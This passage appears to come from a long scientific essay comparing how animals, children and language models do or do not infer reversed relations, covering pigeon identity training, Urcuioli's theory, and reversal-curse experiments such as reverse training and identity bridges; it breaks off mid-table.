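However, none of the three theories implies that producing fluent text is enough for symmetric inference. Horne and Lowe use "naming" more narrowly, to mean that a child connects words with things she can see and hears herself speak. Hayes's theory is about applying a relation in response to a cue, and language models do this very well when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-3 reversed the invented facts almost perfectly that way, so it had the rule, but it did not apply the rule when it stored the facts.

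The way models learn explains why having the rule did not help. A person who learns that a triangle goes with red can think "and red goes with the triangle" at that moment, and remember both. A model has the same reasoning skill but no occasion to use it during finetuning, because it never writes down what a sentence implies.

Lampinen and colleagues had Gemini write out the implications of its training documents, then trained it on those implications. After this, it answered most of the reverse questions. This resembles Horne and Lowe's account of a person who repeats "line green" during training. Lampinen and colleagues do not make the comparison, but it suggests that some human symmetry may come from what people say to themselves while learning rather than from how memory stores a pair.

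Experimenters could test this by having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud during training, which interferes with inner speech. If people then reversed fewer pairs but still learned the forward direction, inner speech would be part of the explanation. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kahana's students had little time to rehearse each pair of words backwards and still recalled the pairs equally well in both directions.

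Language models are stronger evidence against the opposite claim, that a learner needs a bias towards symmetry to learn language at all. They learn to use a huge vocabulary even though their training method mostly stores each fact in the direction in which it appears. They can do this because ordinary text uses words in many orders, so the training data include both directions for most common words.

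This does not settle how children learn, because a model reads far more text than any child hears. A child often has to learn a word from a few examples, so a bias that halves the number she needs could matter a great deal, even if a learner with unlimited text can do without it.

### What is left of the case for language

Pigeons and sea lions have reversed pairs, so language is not necessary for symmetric inference. It may still be true that only creatures with language reverse arbitrary pairs readily, without special preparation such as identity training or practice in both directions. No animal has clearly done this, while human adults do it even when it loses them points. But adults have a lifetime of practice as well as a language, and the evidence does not show which of these explains the difference.

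Studying chimpanzees that have learned symbols is one way to tell the two theories apart. In *(Non-)Emergence of Symmetry in Chimpanzees*, Tomonaga (2008) reports that the symbol-trained chimpanzee Ai, after learning to match names and objects in one direction, did not spontaneously match them in the other. Both Ai and a chimpanzee with no language training improved gradually with repeated training and testing, and learning symbols gave Ai no obvious advantage. These results fit Hayes's theory better than Horne and Lowe's, though two chimpanzees cannot settle the matter and Ai's symbols were much simpler than a human language.

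Chartier and Rey describe what different results from infants and animals would imply. If infants can infer symmetry before they talk and other animals cannot, symmetry might be a prerequisite for language. This would still be difficult to prove, because it would require suppressing the ability and showing that language suffered. If both animals and infants who cannot yet talk can infer symmetry, it might be one of several building blocks of language. If only people can do so, and only after they learn to talk, the ability is probably a by-product of language. If animals have the ability but infants do not show it before language, symmetry and language are separate.

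They also recommended looking for weaker signs in animals, such as learning a reversed pair faster than a switched one. Chartier and Fagot later found this in baboons, which makes a sharp divide between people and other animals less likely. For infants, Chartier and Rey recommended training with long gaps between pairs and a fully random order, so that nothing in the sequence teaches the reverse. The home-video study probably had the gaps, but if it followed the adult version, it lacked the random order.

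## Can many examples of reversal teach the rule?

If Hayes's relational frame theory is right, an animal that learns enough pairs in both directions should start reversing new pairs after learning them in only one direction.

In multiple-exemplar training, an experimenter trains a pigeon in both directions on several pairs, such as C–D and E–F, then trains it only from A to B and tests whether it goes from B to A. If the experimenter also rewards the pigeon for going from B to A before the test, it may learn both directions, but that doesn't show that it inferred one from the other. Likewise, a language model has a chance to learn a rule when its training data includes reversals of other facts, but adding "B is A" itself gives the model the answer.

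Holth, in *Multiple Exemplar Training*, calls this training successful when teaching a sample of cases produces the whole range of behaviour. He notes that psychologists often explain a general skill by a history of such training. But this explains symmetry only if training with many examples reliably produces it, and it has not done so in animals.

### Rio the sea lion

The most famous success is Rio, a California sea lion at the University of California, Santa Cruz. *Rio, the Logical Sea Lion* (Crabb, 1993) describes how she learned to match a silhouette of a crab with one of a tulip, and later the tulip with a radio. She then matched the crab with the radio without being taught to. This shows transitivity, not symmetry, because Rio followed both links in the direction she had learned.

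In *A California sea lion (Zalophus californianus) is capable of forming equivalence relations* (1993), Ronald Schusterman and David Kastak tested whether a sea lion named Rio could reverse relations she had learned. They used 30 sets of three shapes, A, B and C, and in every set taught her to choose B when she saw A, and C when she saw B. With 12 of the sets, she also practised the reversed and combined relations. To test whether she had learned a general rule, they then had her choose A when she saw C in the other 18 sets, and she passed.

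Going from C to A means following both links backwards, from C to B and from B to A. Rio's success therefore required symmetry as well as transitivity, as Sidman's reading lesson did. Her success is good evidence that a sea lion can reverse new pairs after practising with other pairs.

Rio's success is weaker evidence that the practice taught her to reverse relations. She was one animal with long experience of matching tasks, and her training had several parts, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Sea lions also readily choose by elimination, as Nack the beluga may have done, so a convincing test must include wrong options that the animal cannot rule out.

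### Pigeons with years of practice

*Failure to find symmetry in pigeons after multiple exemplar training* (Gómez Bujedo, García García and Pérez Fernández, 2014) reports a 46-month experiment in which four pigeons did not develop symmetry despite practice in both directions. The birds learned arbitrary pairs from A to B and from B to A, then more pairs in both directions. Under the hypothesis that such practice is enough, symmetry should have emerged gradually as the examples accumulated.

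Four pigeons are too few to show that multiple-exemplar training never works in the species. Other pigeons have passed symmetry tests, but usually after several changes to their training. Lionello‐DeNolf found that many recent animal studies combined multiple-exemplar training with other modifications, which makes the effect of the exemplars hard to isolate.

Animals can learn some other general rules from many examples. Pigeons and monkeys that practise with enough pictures can learn to judge whether two new pictures are the same or different. One likely reason is that everything they need for this judgement is on the screen. To reverse an arbitrary pair, an animal also has to remember which stimulus went with which, and use that memory in a direction it has never practised. A rule such as "pairs work both ways" does not help an animal that cannot recall the first member of a pair when shown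 the second.

### Children who needed one example

Young children sometimes need very few examples. *Exemplar Training and a Derived Transformation of Function in Accordance with Symmetry* (Barnes-Holmes, Barnes-Holmes and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments with 16 children aged four and five in County Dublin. In most of the experiments, a child earned a bead for picking up, say, a toy car when the experimenter waved and a doll when she clapped. In the test, the experimenter put the car or the doll on the table, looked down and waited for the child to wave or clap. To pass, the child had to get all eight trials right, which a child who was guessing would do less than 1% of the time.

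Only three of the 16 children passed the first test. The experimenter later taught the other 13 to go from object to action with one set. She then introduced new objects, such as a storybook and a flower, and new actions, such as holding the arms out or in, and again trained only one direction before testing the other. Eleven children passed after learning one set in both directions. The other two made a single mistake on that test and passed after learning a second set.

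Practice with the task itself does not explain the improvement. In each group of four, the researchers planned to begin the reversal training after one failed test for the first child, two for the next, and so on. One boy failed with four different sets, scoring 6, 4, 0 and 3 out of 8. He then learned the fourth set in both directions and scored 8 out of 8 with the fifth. Eight children returned about two months later, and all passed with new objects and actions.

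Barnes-Holmes and colleagues point out that this is much faster than Rio's training. They think the children could already reverse pairs and learned from the examples that this game required it. They don't claim to have taught the children symmetry from scratch, which would require much younger children. They had avoided matching-to-sample because its resemblance to preschool exercises might have prompted the children to treat the pairs as going together.

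The scores support this explanation. A child who always waved would have got four of the eight trials right, but two children scored zero on one of their tests. They had evidently noticed which object was on the table and consistently responded with the wrong action, so these two at least seem to have misunderstood the game.

The experiment is not quite a symmetry test, because most of the children learned to choose an object but were tested on performing an action. It does bear on the theory that people reverse pairs by naming them. All the children had learned names for the objects and actions, and four said them aloud on every trial. Three of those four still failed at first, so naming each item was not enough. But Barnes-Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have needed to join the names in a phrase, and that the reversal training may have prompted them to do this.

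### Thousands of examples for a language model

Berglund and colleagues similarly gave GPT-3 examples of reversal. Half of its 3,600 training documents covered 30 extra facts in both orders, though never both orders in one document. GPT-3 still failed to reverse the facts it had seen in only one order. A smaller version of the model failed completely, even with 100 two-way facts and many more wordings of each. The researchers call this a failure of meta-learning, or learning from experience how to learn.

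Thirty or even 100 facts may be too few for a neural network to learn the rule. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) made up 10,000 pairs of names from random code words and trained a small model from scratch on sentences such as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42". The training data included every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse. After 500 passes through the data, the model got none of the other 5,000 pairs right when tested in reverse.

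This is close to a pure test of multiple-exemplar training because the relation was always the same, every pair was one-to-one, and the model had 5,000 examples of reversal. Lampinen and colleagues obtained almost the same result when they supplied the reverses of 19,800 facts and withheld only 200.

Golovneva and colleagues write that a child can learn such a rule from just a few observations in both directions. The children in the Dublin experiment probably knew the rule beforehand, so their results support this claim less than they seem to. GPT-3 also knew the rule in a sense, since it could reverse a fact in its prompt almost perfectly. But one or two examples led the children to use the skill on what they had just learned, while the examples in GPT-3's training data did not lead it to do the same.

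### A rule for facts in the prompt

Examples can teach a model to reverse facts that it reads in its prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* shows this with models trained only on an artificial world, so they could not have learned the rule elsewhere. The world consisted of groups of three invented people. In one group, Edward is Gabriel's husband and Gabriel is Michael's friend.

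The training groups included both directions of every relation, such as "Edward is the husband of Gabriel" and "Gabriel is the wife of Edward", along with everyone's job. Another 500 groups, kept for testing, included only one direction. The researchers varied the number of training groups from 2,000 to 200,000 and usually described each group in ten differently worded paragraphs.

To test the rule by itself, the researchers wrote prompts about people who had never appeared in training, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", which the model should complete with A. Models trained on 2,000 groups almost never did. With more groups, accuracy rose sharply and eventually passed 95%. When they phrased the second part as a question, accuracy rose only after 20,000 groups and reached about 85%.

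The models apparently needed examples involving many different people to learn the rule. Even when the researchers described the same 2,000 groups in up to 100 ways, the models could not apply it to new people. Learning the rule does not require a large network, since a three-layer model completed about 85% of the prompts when trained on enough groups.

The prompts leave some doubt about what the models had learned. Each prompt named only two people, so a model could succeed by copying the name missing from the second sentence, without having learned how "father" and "son" are related. A better test would add a third person or a relation that does not reverse. Still, the models had learned some general procedure, because they succeeded with names they had never seen together.

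The results were different when the models had to use facts stored in their weights. Suppose a model has read during training that A is the father of B. The researchers could ask about the missing fact in two ways:

- "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but A still comes first and the answer is still B, as in the training sentence.
- "B is the son of whom?" gives B and asks for A, so it reverses the order of the names.

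Models that had learned from the smaller sets correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that kept the trained order, but did far worse when the order was reversed. The gap was just as large for symmetric relations such as friendship, where the model does not have to work out a different relation. The paper therefore attributes the reversal curse to word order.

That conclusion fits the other evidence, but the high scores don't prove that the models understood inverse relations. In each test group, only one person's name ever followed A's in a sentence. A model could therefore answer "Who is the son of A?" by recalling the name that came after A's, without using the meaning of "son". This would explain how models trained on 2,000 groups answered these questions so well even though they failed almost every prompt about new people.

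Accuracy on these stored facts also fell as the number of training groups grew, dropping below 5% with 200,000 groups. The paper suggests that the models had too many people to remember. More examples thus made the models better at applying a rule to new names in the prompt but worse at recalling facts from training.

The two abilities can explain why the extra examples did not help GPT-3. Examples teach a model what to do with a fact in its prompt, which GPT-3 had already learned from ordinary text, so another 30 or 100 had little to add. To answer the reverse question without the fact in its prompt, GPT-3 would also have needed to store A in a form that B could retrieve, and reversing other facts did not make it do so. This may depend on how a model represents facts, because Wang and Sun have built models that work with whole concepts and do learn the rule from examples.

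### Training on the text backwards

Another approach is to supply the reverse of every fact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* did this for people's jobs, with sentences such as "A works as a chef" and "chef is the job of A". This training made its forward and reverse scores almost identical. But both kinds of question named the person and asked for the job, so they did not test whether a model could name the person when given the job.

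Golovneva and colleagues provide better evidence with a method that they call reverse training. They make a backward copy of each training text, shuffle the copies together with the originals and train the model on both by ordinary next-token prediction. On the copies, the model in effect predicts the text from right to left, and the product of its predictions is again the probability of the whole text:

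P(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = P(x_L) × P(x_L₋₁ | x_L) × … × P(x₁ | x₂, …, x_L)

For the sentence "A is B", this means predicting A from B, which ordinary training leaves out.

The backward copy must keep names intact. Reversing the order of all the words turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which doesn't help answer an ordinary question. The researchers therefore tried two other methods. One uses a program to detect names and keeps each name in its normal order. The other cuts the text into chunks of random length, differently on every pass, and reverses the order of the chunks but not the words inside them.

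On the 10,000 code-word pairs, reversing the word order while keeping names whole raised accuracy on the missing reverses from zero to 100%. Reversing the order of every word, including those within names, gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. Reversing the order of random chunks also reached 100%, provided the chunks could be at least as long as the names.

Reverse training also worked on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. Models trained with backward copies that kept names whole produced a person's full name from all six facts 99.0% of the time, compared with zero after ordinary training. They still failed when given only a birth date. Golovneva and colleagues think this is because the name comes after all the other facts in a backward biography, so the model associates the name with the whole combination and not with any single fact.

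The models' recall depended closely on word order. Models that gave the full name almost every time could give the surname alone only 0.3% of the time, apparently because they had to produce the first name before the surname. Models trained on word-by-word reversals, which put the surname first, gave the surname alone 99.3% of the time but never the full name.

### Why supplying the reverse is not inference

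These successes do not show symmetry. The backward copy of "A is B" puts B before A, so the model is trained to predict A from B for the same fact that researchers later test.

The model does have to transfer knowledge, because it learns the reverse from backward text and then answers in ordinary English. Golovneva and colleagues compare the backward text to a second language, and knowledge can pass between languages. But this transfer doesn't require inferring the reverse, just as a person who learns in French that B is A can say so in English without inferring it from "A is B".

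If reverse training taught a general rule, a model trained on a lot of backward text should be able to reverse a new fact from its forward version alone. Golovneva and colleagues tested this with 1.4-billion-parameter models. They pretrained some on two trillion tokens of normal text, and others on one trillion tokens forwards and the same trillion backwards. They then finetuned the models on facts about invented celebrities, with or without backward copies.

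| Pretraining | Finetuning on the new facts | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Normal and backward | Normal | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Normal | Normal and backward, random chunks | 96.3% | 70.7% |
| Normal and backward | Normal and backward, names kept whole | 78.3% | 2.3% |

*Accuracy on reverse questions in the experiments of Golovneva and colleagues. Each column covers facts that the normal text gave only in the opposite order.*

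A trillion tokens of backward text did not help the model reverse new facts learned in one order. It could reverse them only when the finetuning data included backward copies of them. This is perhaps the largest test of whether examples of reversal carry over to new facts, but it is imperfect because the examples were backward strings of words rather than ordinary sentences that state the inverse relation. Most of the backward text also reversed every word, including those in names.

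Reverse training can still be useful. Given ten attempts, a model pretrained on backward text found a celebrity from a parent's name in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on normal text with the same amount of computing. Both scores are low because the models were small. With random chunks, the average score on nine standard benchmarks was 48.8%, slightly below the 49.4% of the model that used the same computing on twice as much normal text. A model that read the same text only forwards, with half the computing, scored 47.5%. The method is therefore most useful when text is scarcer than computing power.

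When Lampinen and colleagues trained Gemini on its own written inferences, they too supplied the reverse, but in ordinary sentences. Gemini inferred "B is A" itself, but with the original fact in its prompt. The finetuning then taught it the reverse directly.

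## Why might training on identity help pigeons and transformers?

Practice at reversing some pairs rarely teaches a pigeon or a language model to reverse a new one. Identity training, which pairs each stimulus with itself, has sometimes worked, though it seems even less relevant. Pigeons that learned to match A with B, A with A, and B with B have then matched B with A without being taught to. A small language model reversed about half of a set of invented marriages after extra training on sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob".

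### Pigeons that matched pictures to themselves

Frank and Wasserman (2005), in *Associative Symmetry in the Pigeon After Successive Matching‐to‐Sample Training*, reported the first clear case of symmetry in pigeons. They used successive matching, which shows pictures one at a time. After seeing a snail, for example, a pigeon got food for pecking a butterfly but not for pecking a plant. They mixed these arbitrary pairs with identity trials, in which a pigeon that had just seen a snail got food for pecking the snail again but not for pecking a flower.

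In the test, the pigeons saw the butterfly or the plant first and then the snail. They pecked the snail more after the butterfly, and this preference was as strong as the one in the trained direction.

Two further experiments suggested that the identity trials mattered. Pigeons trained only on arbitrary pairs showed no symmetry. Another group also showed none after the same training, but showed some once Frank and Wasserman retrained them with identity trials mixed in. The effect was weaker than in the first experiment, so Frank and Wasserman suggested that pigeons may need to learn identity and arbitrary pairs together from the start.

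The obvious explanation is that identity trials familiarize the bird with every picture in both positions. Sidman and Tailby required this exposure for a fair test, and it was the original reason for including identity trials.

But familiarity with each item in both positions is not enough to produce symmetry. Urcuioli describes a 2007 dissertation in which Frank trained pigeons to go from A to B, from C to A and from B to D. The birds had therefore seen A come second and B come first, but they still did not go from B to A. Allen-Zhu and Li's language models also failed to reverse what they had learned, despite such familiarity.

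Frank also ruled out the idea that pigeons only need to learn a general concept of sameness. She trained other birds to match A to B and taught them to match two unrelated sets of stimuli, C and D, to themselves. These birds showed no symmetry either. To produce symmetry, identity training therefore has to use the same stimuli as the arbitrary pairs.

### Red first and red second

Urcuioli proposed in 2008 that pigeons treat a red light that comes first in a trial and a red light that comes second as different stimuli. If so, when an experimenter reverses a familiar pair to test for symmetry, the bird sees two stimuli that it has never learned to connect.

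Pigeons treat a stimulus in a new place as a different stimulus. In one experiment, birds learned to match lines to identical lines, with the first line always on the centre key. When the first line appeared on a side key instead, their accuracy dropped almost to chance. Other birds practised with the first stimulus sometimes on the left key and sometimes on the right, and they were about 80% correct when it moved to the centre.

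When the location varies, it does not help the bird predict which choice brings food, so the bird learns to ignore it. Order is harder to make irrelevant, because whether pecking the second stimulus brings food always depends on which stimulus came first.

Suppose a pigeon learns that food follows if it pecks a triangle after red, or horizontal lines after green. It also learns to match each colour and each shape to itself. Urcuioli's theory then predicts symmetry in four steps:

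1. Rewarded trials put their two stimuli in the same class. Red followed by a triangle produces the class {red-first, triangle-second}, and green followed by lines produces {green-first, lines-second}.
2. Identity trials do the same, producing {red-first, red-second} and {triangle-first, triangle-second}, and similar classes for green and lines.
3. Classes that share a member merge. Red-first and triangle-second each belong to two classes, so the result is one large class of red-first, red-second, triangle-first and triangle-second. Green and lines form another.
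4. A pigeon pecks more at a stimulus in the same class as the one before it. Triangle-first and red-second are now in the same class, so after a triangle the bird pecks red more than green.

Without the identity trials, triangle-first and red-second belong to no class. The theory also explains both of Frank's failures. Training from A to B, C to A and B to D gives three classes with no member in common, because A-first and A-second count as different stimuli. Identity training with C and D does not connect to A or B.

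The theory implicitly assumes that once red-first and triangle-second are in the same class, the link between them works both ways, because the members of a class have no order. Identity training connects this existing link to the stimuli in the test, where triangle comes first and red comes second.

The same reasoning applies to transitivity. A pigeon that learns to go from A to B and from B to C should not go from A to C, because B comes second in one pair and first in the other. Adding identity trials with B should connect the two pairs. Urcuioli reports that two pigeons given these identity trials showed transitivity, while two trained without them did not.

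### Predicting the wrong answer

The theory's most surprising prediction concerns oddity training, which rewards a pigeon for pecking a stimulus that differs from the one before. Suppose the bird learns the same colour–shape pairs and matches each shape to itself, but has to peck green after red and red after green. Every stimulus still appears both first and second.

Red-first now belongs with green-second, so the triangle class contains red-first, triangle-first, triangle-second and green-second. In the test, the pigeon should peck green after a triangle, even though in training it earned food for pecking the triangle after red and never after green.

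Pigeons did this, and Urcuioli calls the result antisymmetry. He and Melissa Swisher found it again in a later experiment, when they trained the birds on oddity with the shapes and identity with the colours. Neither familiarity nor a general habit of reversing pairs would explain why the birds consistently preferred the wrong answer.

If one oddity task reverses the bird's preference, two should reverse it twice and restore symmetry. *Concurrent Identity Training is not Necessary for Associative Symmetry in Successive Matching* (Campos, Urcuioli and Swisher, 2014) tested this with five pigeons that learned the colour–shape pairs, colour oddity and shape oddity. Four showed symmetry, and the fifth showed a nonsignificant trend in the same direction.

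The researchers then retrained these birds, replacing one oddity task with identity matching. Three of the five switched to antisymmetry, as the theory predicts, but for one of the three the result was significant only if Campos and colleagues left out the last two of the eight test sessions, in which the bird had nearly stopped pecking on probe trials. The other two birds showed no preference.

Pigeons do not need identity training to pass a symmetry test. This counts against Frank and Wasserman's suggestion that pigeons may have to learn identity, and supports Urcuioli's theory, in which identity training is only one way to connect the stimuli.

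The result also changes how to interpret a passing score. According to the theory, after two oddity tasks, red-first belongs to one class and red-second to the other. A bird that pecks red after a triangle would then pass the test without treating red and the triangle as interchangeable. Psychologists usually want a symmetry test to show that the animal does treat them as interchangeable.

The control group's results were harder to reconcile with the theory. Its five pigeons learned the colour–shape pairs and colour oddity, but their third task was to peck blue after a triangle and white after lines. According to the theory, the triangle and the lines should not have joined the classes needed for the test, so the birds should have shown no preference. Two showed none, but the other three showed clear antisymmetry.

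Campos and colleagues suggest that these three birds mistook green for blue and red for white. A bird trained to peck blue after a triangle would then also peck green after a triangle. All three birds used the same chamber, where the colours looked slightly different from those in the other chamber. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results and acknowledge that it still needs testing.

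### Rats, monkeys and side-by-side choices

The pigeon results come from few birds and few laboratories. Navarro and Wasserman cite two replications of Frank and Wasserman's finding, both by Urcuioli's group, and two studies with conflicting results.

One of the conflicting studies used rats. FORRT's *Associative Symmetry, Antisymmetry, and a Theory of Pigeons' Equivalence‐Class Formation*, an entry in a database that tracks replications, summarizes the 2015 experiment, which gave rats similar training with smells. None of the seven rats showed much evidence of symmetry. This suggests that identity training does not help all animals learn symmetry, though it does not refute Urcuioli's theory, which he offered as an account of pigeons.

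Pigeons also usually fail when they have to choose between two stimuli side by side, even after training that varies the location of the first stimulus. Twelve birds trained this way to match colours to lines chose the correct colour on 49% of reversed trials, where guessing would give 50%. This result is consistent with Urcuioli's theory, because these birds had learned only the arbitrary pairs.

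Sidman's monkeys are harder for the theory to explain, because they failed the symmetry tests despite identity training with every line and colour. They always saw the first stimulus in the centre and the choices at the sides, so identity training would have connected a red patch in the centre with a red patch at the side, just as it is supposed to connect red shown first with red shown second. The difference in location therefore should not have mattered.

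Urcuioli also assumes that animals form separate classes only if they keep meeting combinations that bring no food, which could explain the monkeys' failure. In successive matching, half of all trials go unrewarded, however well the bird has learned. When an animal chooses between two stimuli, it makes fewer mistakes as it learns, so it seldom meets an unrewarded combination. Sidman's monkeys got more than 90% of the trained pairs right.

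Another of the theory's predictions failed. Urcuioli trained four pigeons to match A to B, B to A, and an unrelated set, C, to itself. Under the theory, the birds should not then match A to A, but two of the four did. These two had apparently learned some general rule about sameness, which is not part of the theory. Such a rule cannot explain symmetry, though, since Frank's pigeons had similar training and did not reverse their pairs.

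Urcuioli's theory therefore explains one set of pigeon experiments unusually well, including some results that nobody would have expected without it. It does not yet explain why other animals fail after similar training.

### Reading a name and predicting it

Language models may have a similar problem. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network. Grosse and colleagues suggested that these models store facts about the names they read in different layers from facts about the names they predict. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) develops and tests this idea.

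They argue that a transformer represents Tom Smith one way when it reads his name and another way when it is about to produce it, which they call inconsistency. It therefore stores "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" and "Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith" as facts about different things. A person knows that the host of the 2024 Olympics and the centre of the French Revolution are both Paris, but the model fails to connect its two representations of Tom Smith.

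To test this, Wang and Sun removed the names. They gave each invented person or thing a single embedding, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. The model received these embeddings as input and chose its answer from the same set of people and things, so it did not have to combine the parts of a name to represent a person.

The training data covered six pairs of inverse relations. It included every fact in both directions for one group of entities, but in only one direction for a second group. The test was on the missing directions. This is multiple-exemplar training, which has usually failed with both pigeons and language models.

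It worked here, as measured by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, which is 1 if the model ranks that answer first, ½ if second and ⅒ if tenth. Wang and Sun report an average between 0.81 and 0.98 in all 16 versions of the experiment, which used 1 to 18 layers and 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the first group. Each figure is the best score the model reached on the test facts at any point in training, so it somewhat overstates the model's performance.

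Wang and Sun then gave the entities two-part names, like a first name and a surname, with each part shared by ten entities. The models got 0.0% of the reversals right. Changing the number of layers or using the same embeddings to read and predict each part of a name did not help. Sharing embeddings makes "Tom" the same token in both places, but it does not give the model a single representation of Tom Smith.

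This helps explain why examples of reversal helped so little in earlier experiments. The names in Golovneva and colleagues' experiment with 5,000 reversed pairs also consisted of several parts. Wang and Sun's models had even more examples, but their success depended on whether each entity had its own embedding.

In Urcuioli's terms, a name the model reads corresponds to a stimulus that comes first, and a name it predicts corresponds to one that comes second. In both accounts, the failure occurs because what the experimenter regards as one thing is two things to the learner. Wang and Sun do not cite the pigeon research, and Urcuioli was not writing about language models.

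### Names that share parts

Wang and Sun propose a second cause, which they call entanglement. Two people with similar names activate many of the same units in the network, so when training changes what the model stores about one of them, it also changes what it stores about the other.

Let **a** be the model's representation of one person and **b** its representation of another. The lower layers compute **a** from a list of activations **α**, and **b** from **β**. If both people appear in the same training step, **a** changes by

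Δ**a** = −η ‖**α**‖² ∂L/∂**a** − η (**α** · **β**) ∂L/∂**b**

L is the model's error, and η sets the size of the step. The first term changes **a** to reduce the error that **a** caused. The second term adds a correction meant for **b**, and its size depends on the overlap **α** · **β**.

If **α** is (1, 1, 0) and **β** is (0, 1, 1), then ‖**α**‖² is 2 and their overlap is 1. The correction for **b** therefore has half as much weight in **a** as the correction for **a**, and it would have none if **α** and **β** did not overlap.

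Pigeon experiments have no obvious equivalent of this problem, because a red light and a triangle share no parts. But the problem resembles what may have happened to the three control birds that seemed to confuse green with blue.

Wang and Sun redesigned the model to address both causes. To fix the inconsistency, they had it predict the representation that its lower layers form from the next name, instead of the name itself. It learned to pick the right representation from the others in the same training batch. This approach is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

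The redesigned model could reverse facts even when the entities had names. It scored 0.86 with one layer to recognize names and one to process facts, but its score fell to 0.23 with three and 18 layers, respectively. Accuracy also fell as more entities shared each part of a name. Wang and Sun attribute both declines to entanglement, because the distortions build up from layer to layer.

To reduce the entanglement, they first made the network wider so that different names would share fewer active units, which helped a little. Replacing part of the network with a memory layer, which gives each name something close to its own storage, helped much more, although the two versions had almost the same number of parameters. A standard transformer with a memory layer still failed, so the inconsistency has to be fixed first.

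The redesign is more useful for diagnosing the failure than for fixing it. Wang and Sun had to know where in the network the model finishes recognizing a name. They also relied on each name belonging to exactly one entity and each entity having only one name, which is not true of real people. They acknowledge both limits.

Their experiments show why reversal is useful for more than answering trivia questions. Suppose a model has stored "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". It can add 5 and 3, but it has to turn "8 equals Z" into "Z equals 8" before it can use Z in another sum. The redesigned model learned to do this with facts stored in its weights, but standard transformers did not.

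### Teaching a model that Alice is Alice

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Ma and colleagues (2026), leaves the transformer unchanged but adds statements to the training data that map each entity to itself, called an identity bridge. They took the idea from work on transitivity, where such statements helped models go from A to C after learning A to B and B to C. Urcuioli's pigeons also needed identity training to show transitivity.

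Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified model, a transformer with a single layer. Training it only in the forward direction produces no reverse link, but they prove that, under certain assumptions, adding the identity statements creates one. Many different sets of weights would fit the training data equally well, and the proof depends on gradient descent, the usual training method, tending towards a particular one.

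The matrix below illustrates this with a single pair, A and B. Each entry records how strongly reading one item favours a given answer. Forward training sets the A-to-B entry to 1, and x is the untrained B-to-A entry.

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting A | 0 | x |
| Predicting B | 1 | 0 |

Among the matrices that fit the training data, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest sum of singular values. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A small sum favours simple matrices, such as those whose rows are multiples of each other. For a two-by-two matrix with p and q on the diagonal (A to A and B to B), r from A to B and x from B to A, the sum is

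s₁ + s₂ = √(p² + q² + r² + x² + 2|pq − rx|)

With forward data only, p and q are 0 and r is 1, which makes the sum 1 + |x|. The sum is smallest when x is 0, so the model learns nothing about going from B to A.

Identity statements set p and q to 1. The sum becomes √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The simplest matrix that fits the data now has a 1 in every position, including the untrained reverse entry.

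With four equal entries, the model favours A and B equally when it reads B. The relation in the question breaks the tie. Ma and colleagues represent "wife" with the negatives of the numbers that represent "husband", so when the model learns to answer "husband" questions from the B group, it automatically answers "wife" questions from the A group.

This is a strong assumption, because it gives the model the meaning of the inverse relation in advance. Ma and colleagues defend it as a simplified version of what models learn in pretraining. They also fix the model's attention weight for each word and assume the problem has a single best solution. When they trained a one-layer transformer on ten pairs under these conditions, it reversed all ten.

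### Half of the marriages

Ma and colleagues then tried the method on a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. They randomly paired real first names to make 100 married couples and finetuned the model on three kinds of question for each couple:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Bob". They included this question six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice".
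- "The name of Bob is?", with the answer "Bob".

The test used questions like "The wife of Bob is?". The model answered about 50% of them correctly, compared with almost none after forward training alone. Ma and colleagues got about the same result for parent-child relationships.

The effect of weight decay on the model's accuracy fits the theory. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, also favours a small sum of singular values. Accuracy was 12% with the weakest decay listed and 55% with a moderate amount, then fell again as decay increased further.

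The result depended on the wording. When Ma and colleagues replaced the second question with the plainer "The name of Alice is?", the model never learned to reverse the facts, even though both versions state only that Alice is Alice and are equivalent in the simplified theory.

With the plain wording, the model often copied the name in the question. Asked for Bob's wife, it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time. Even with the better wording, it learned this shortcut first and copied the name nearly every time after a few training steps. The copying rate then fell to about 10% before slowly rising again. Repeating the forward facts helped the model learn the reversals.

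The successful wording, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", may teach more than identity. Once the model knows that Alice's husband is Bob, the sentence amounts to "The wife of Bob is Alice", with Bob described instead of named. The model still has to make a connection, because the training text never puts Bob's name before Alice's in this way. But this wording is closer to teaching the reverse than matching A to A is, so the experiment is weaker evidence for identity training itself.

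Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, about 50% for ordinary two-token names, and only 10% for three-token names. This agrees with Wang and Sun's finding that transformers can reverse facts when each entity has a single embedding. The method would therefore probably work poorly for full names such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

### The same square

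The two-by-two matrix closely matches Urcuioli's theory, although Ma and colleagues do not mention pigeons. Reading A corresponds to A-first, and predicting A corresponds to A-second. In both cases, training supplies three of the four cells (A to A, B to B and A to B), and the learner fills in the fourth, B to A.

The matrix even reproduces antisymmetry. The pigeons had two colours and two shapes, so each entry can measure how strongly the first stimulus favours its match over the alternative. Identity training then gives an entry of 1, and oddity training −1. With these values, the formula gives the x that minimizes the sum.

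| Extra training | A to A | B to B | Best value of x | What pigeons did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No symmetry |
| Identity with both sets | 1 | 1 | 1 | Symmetry |
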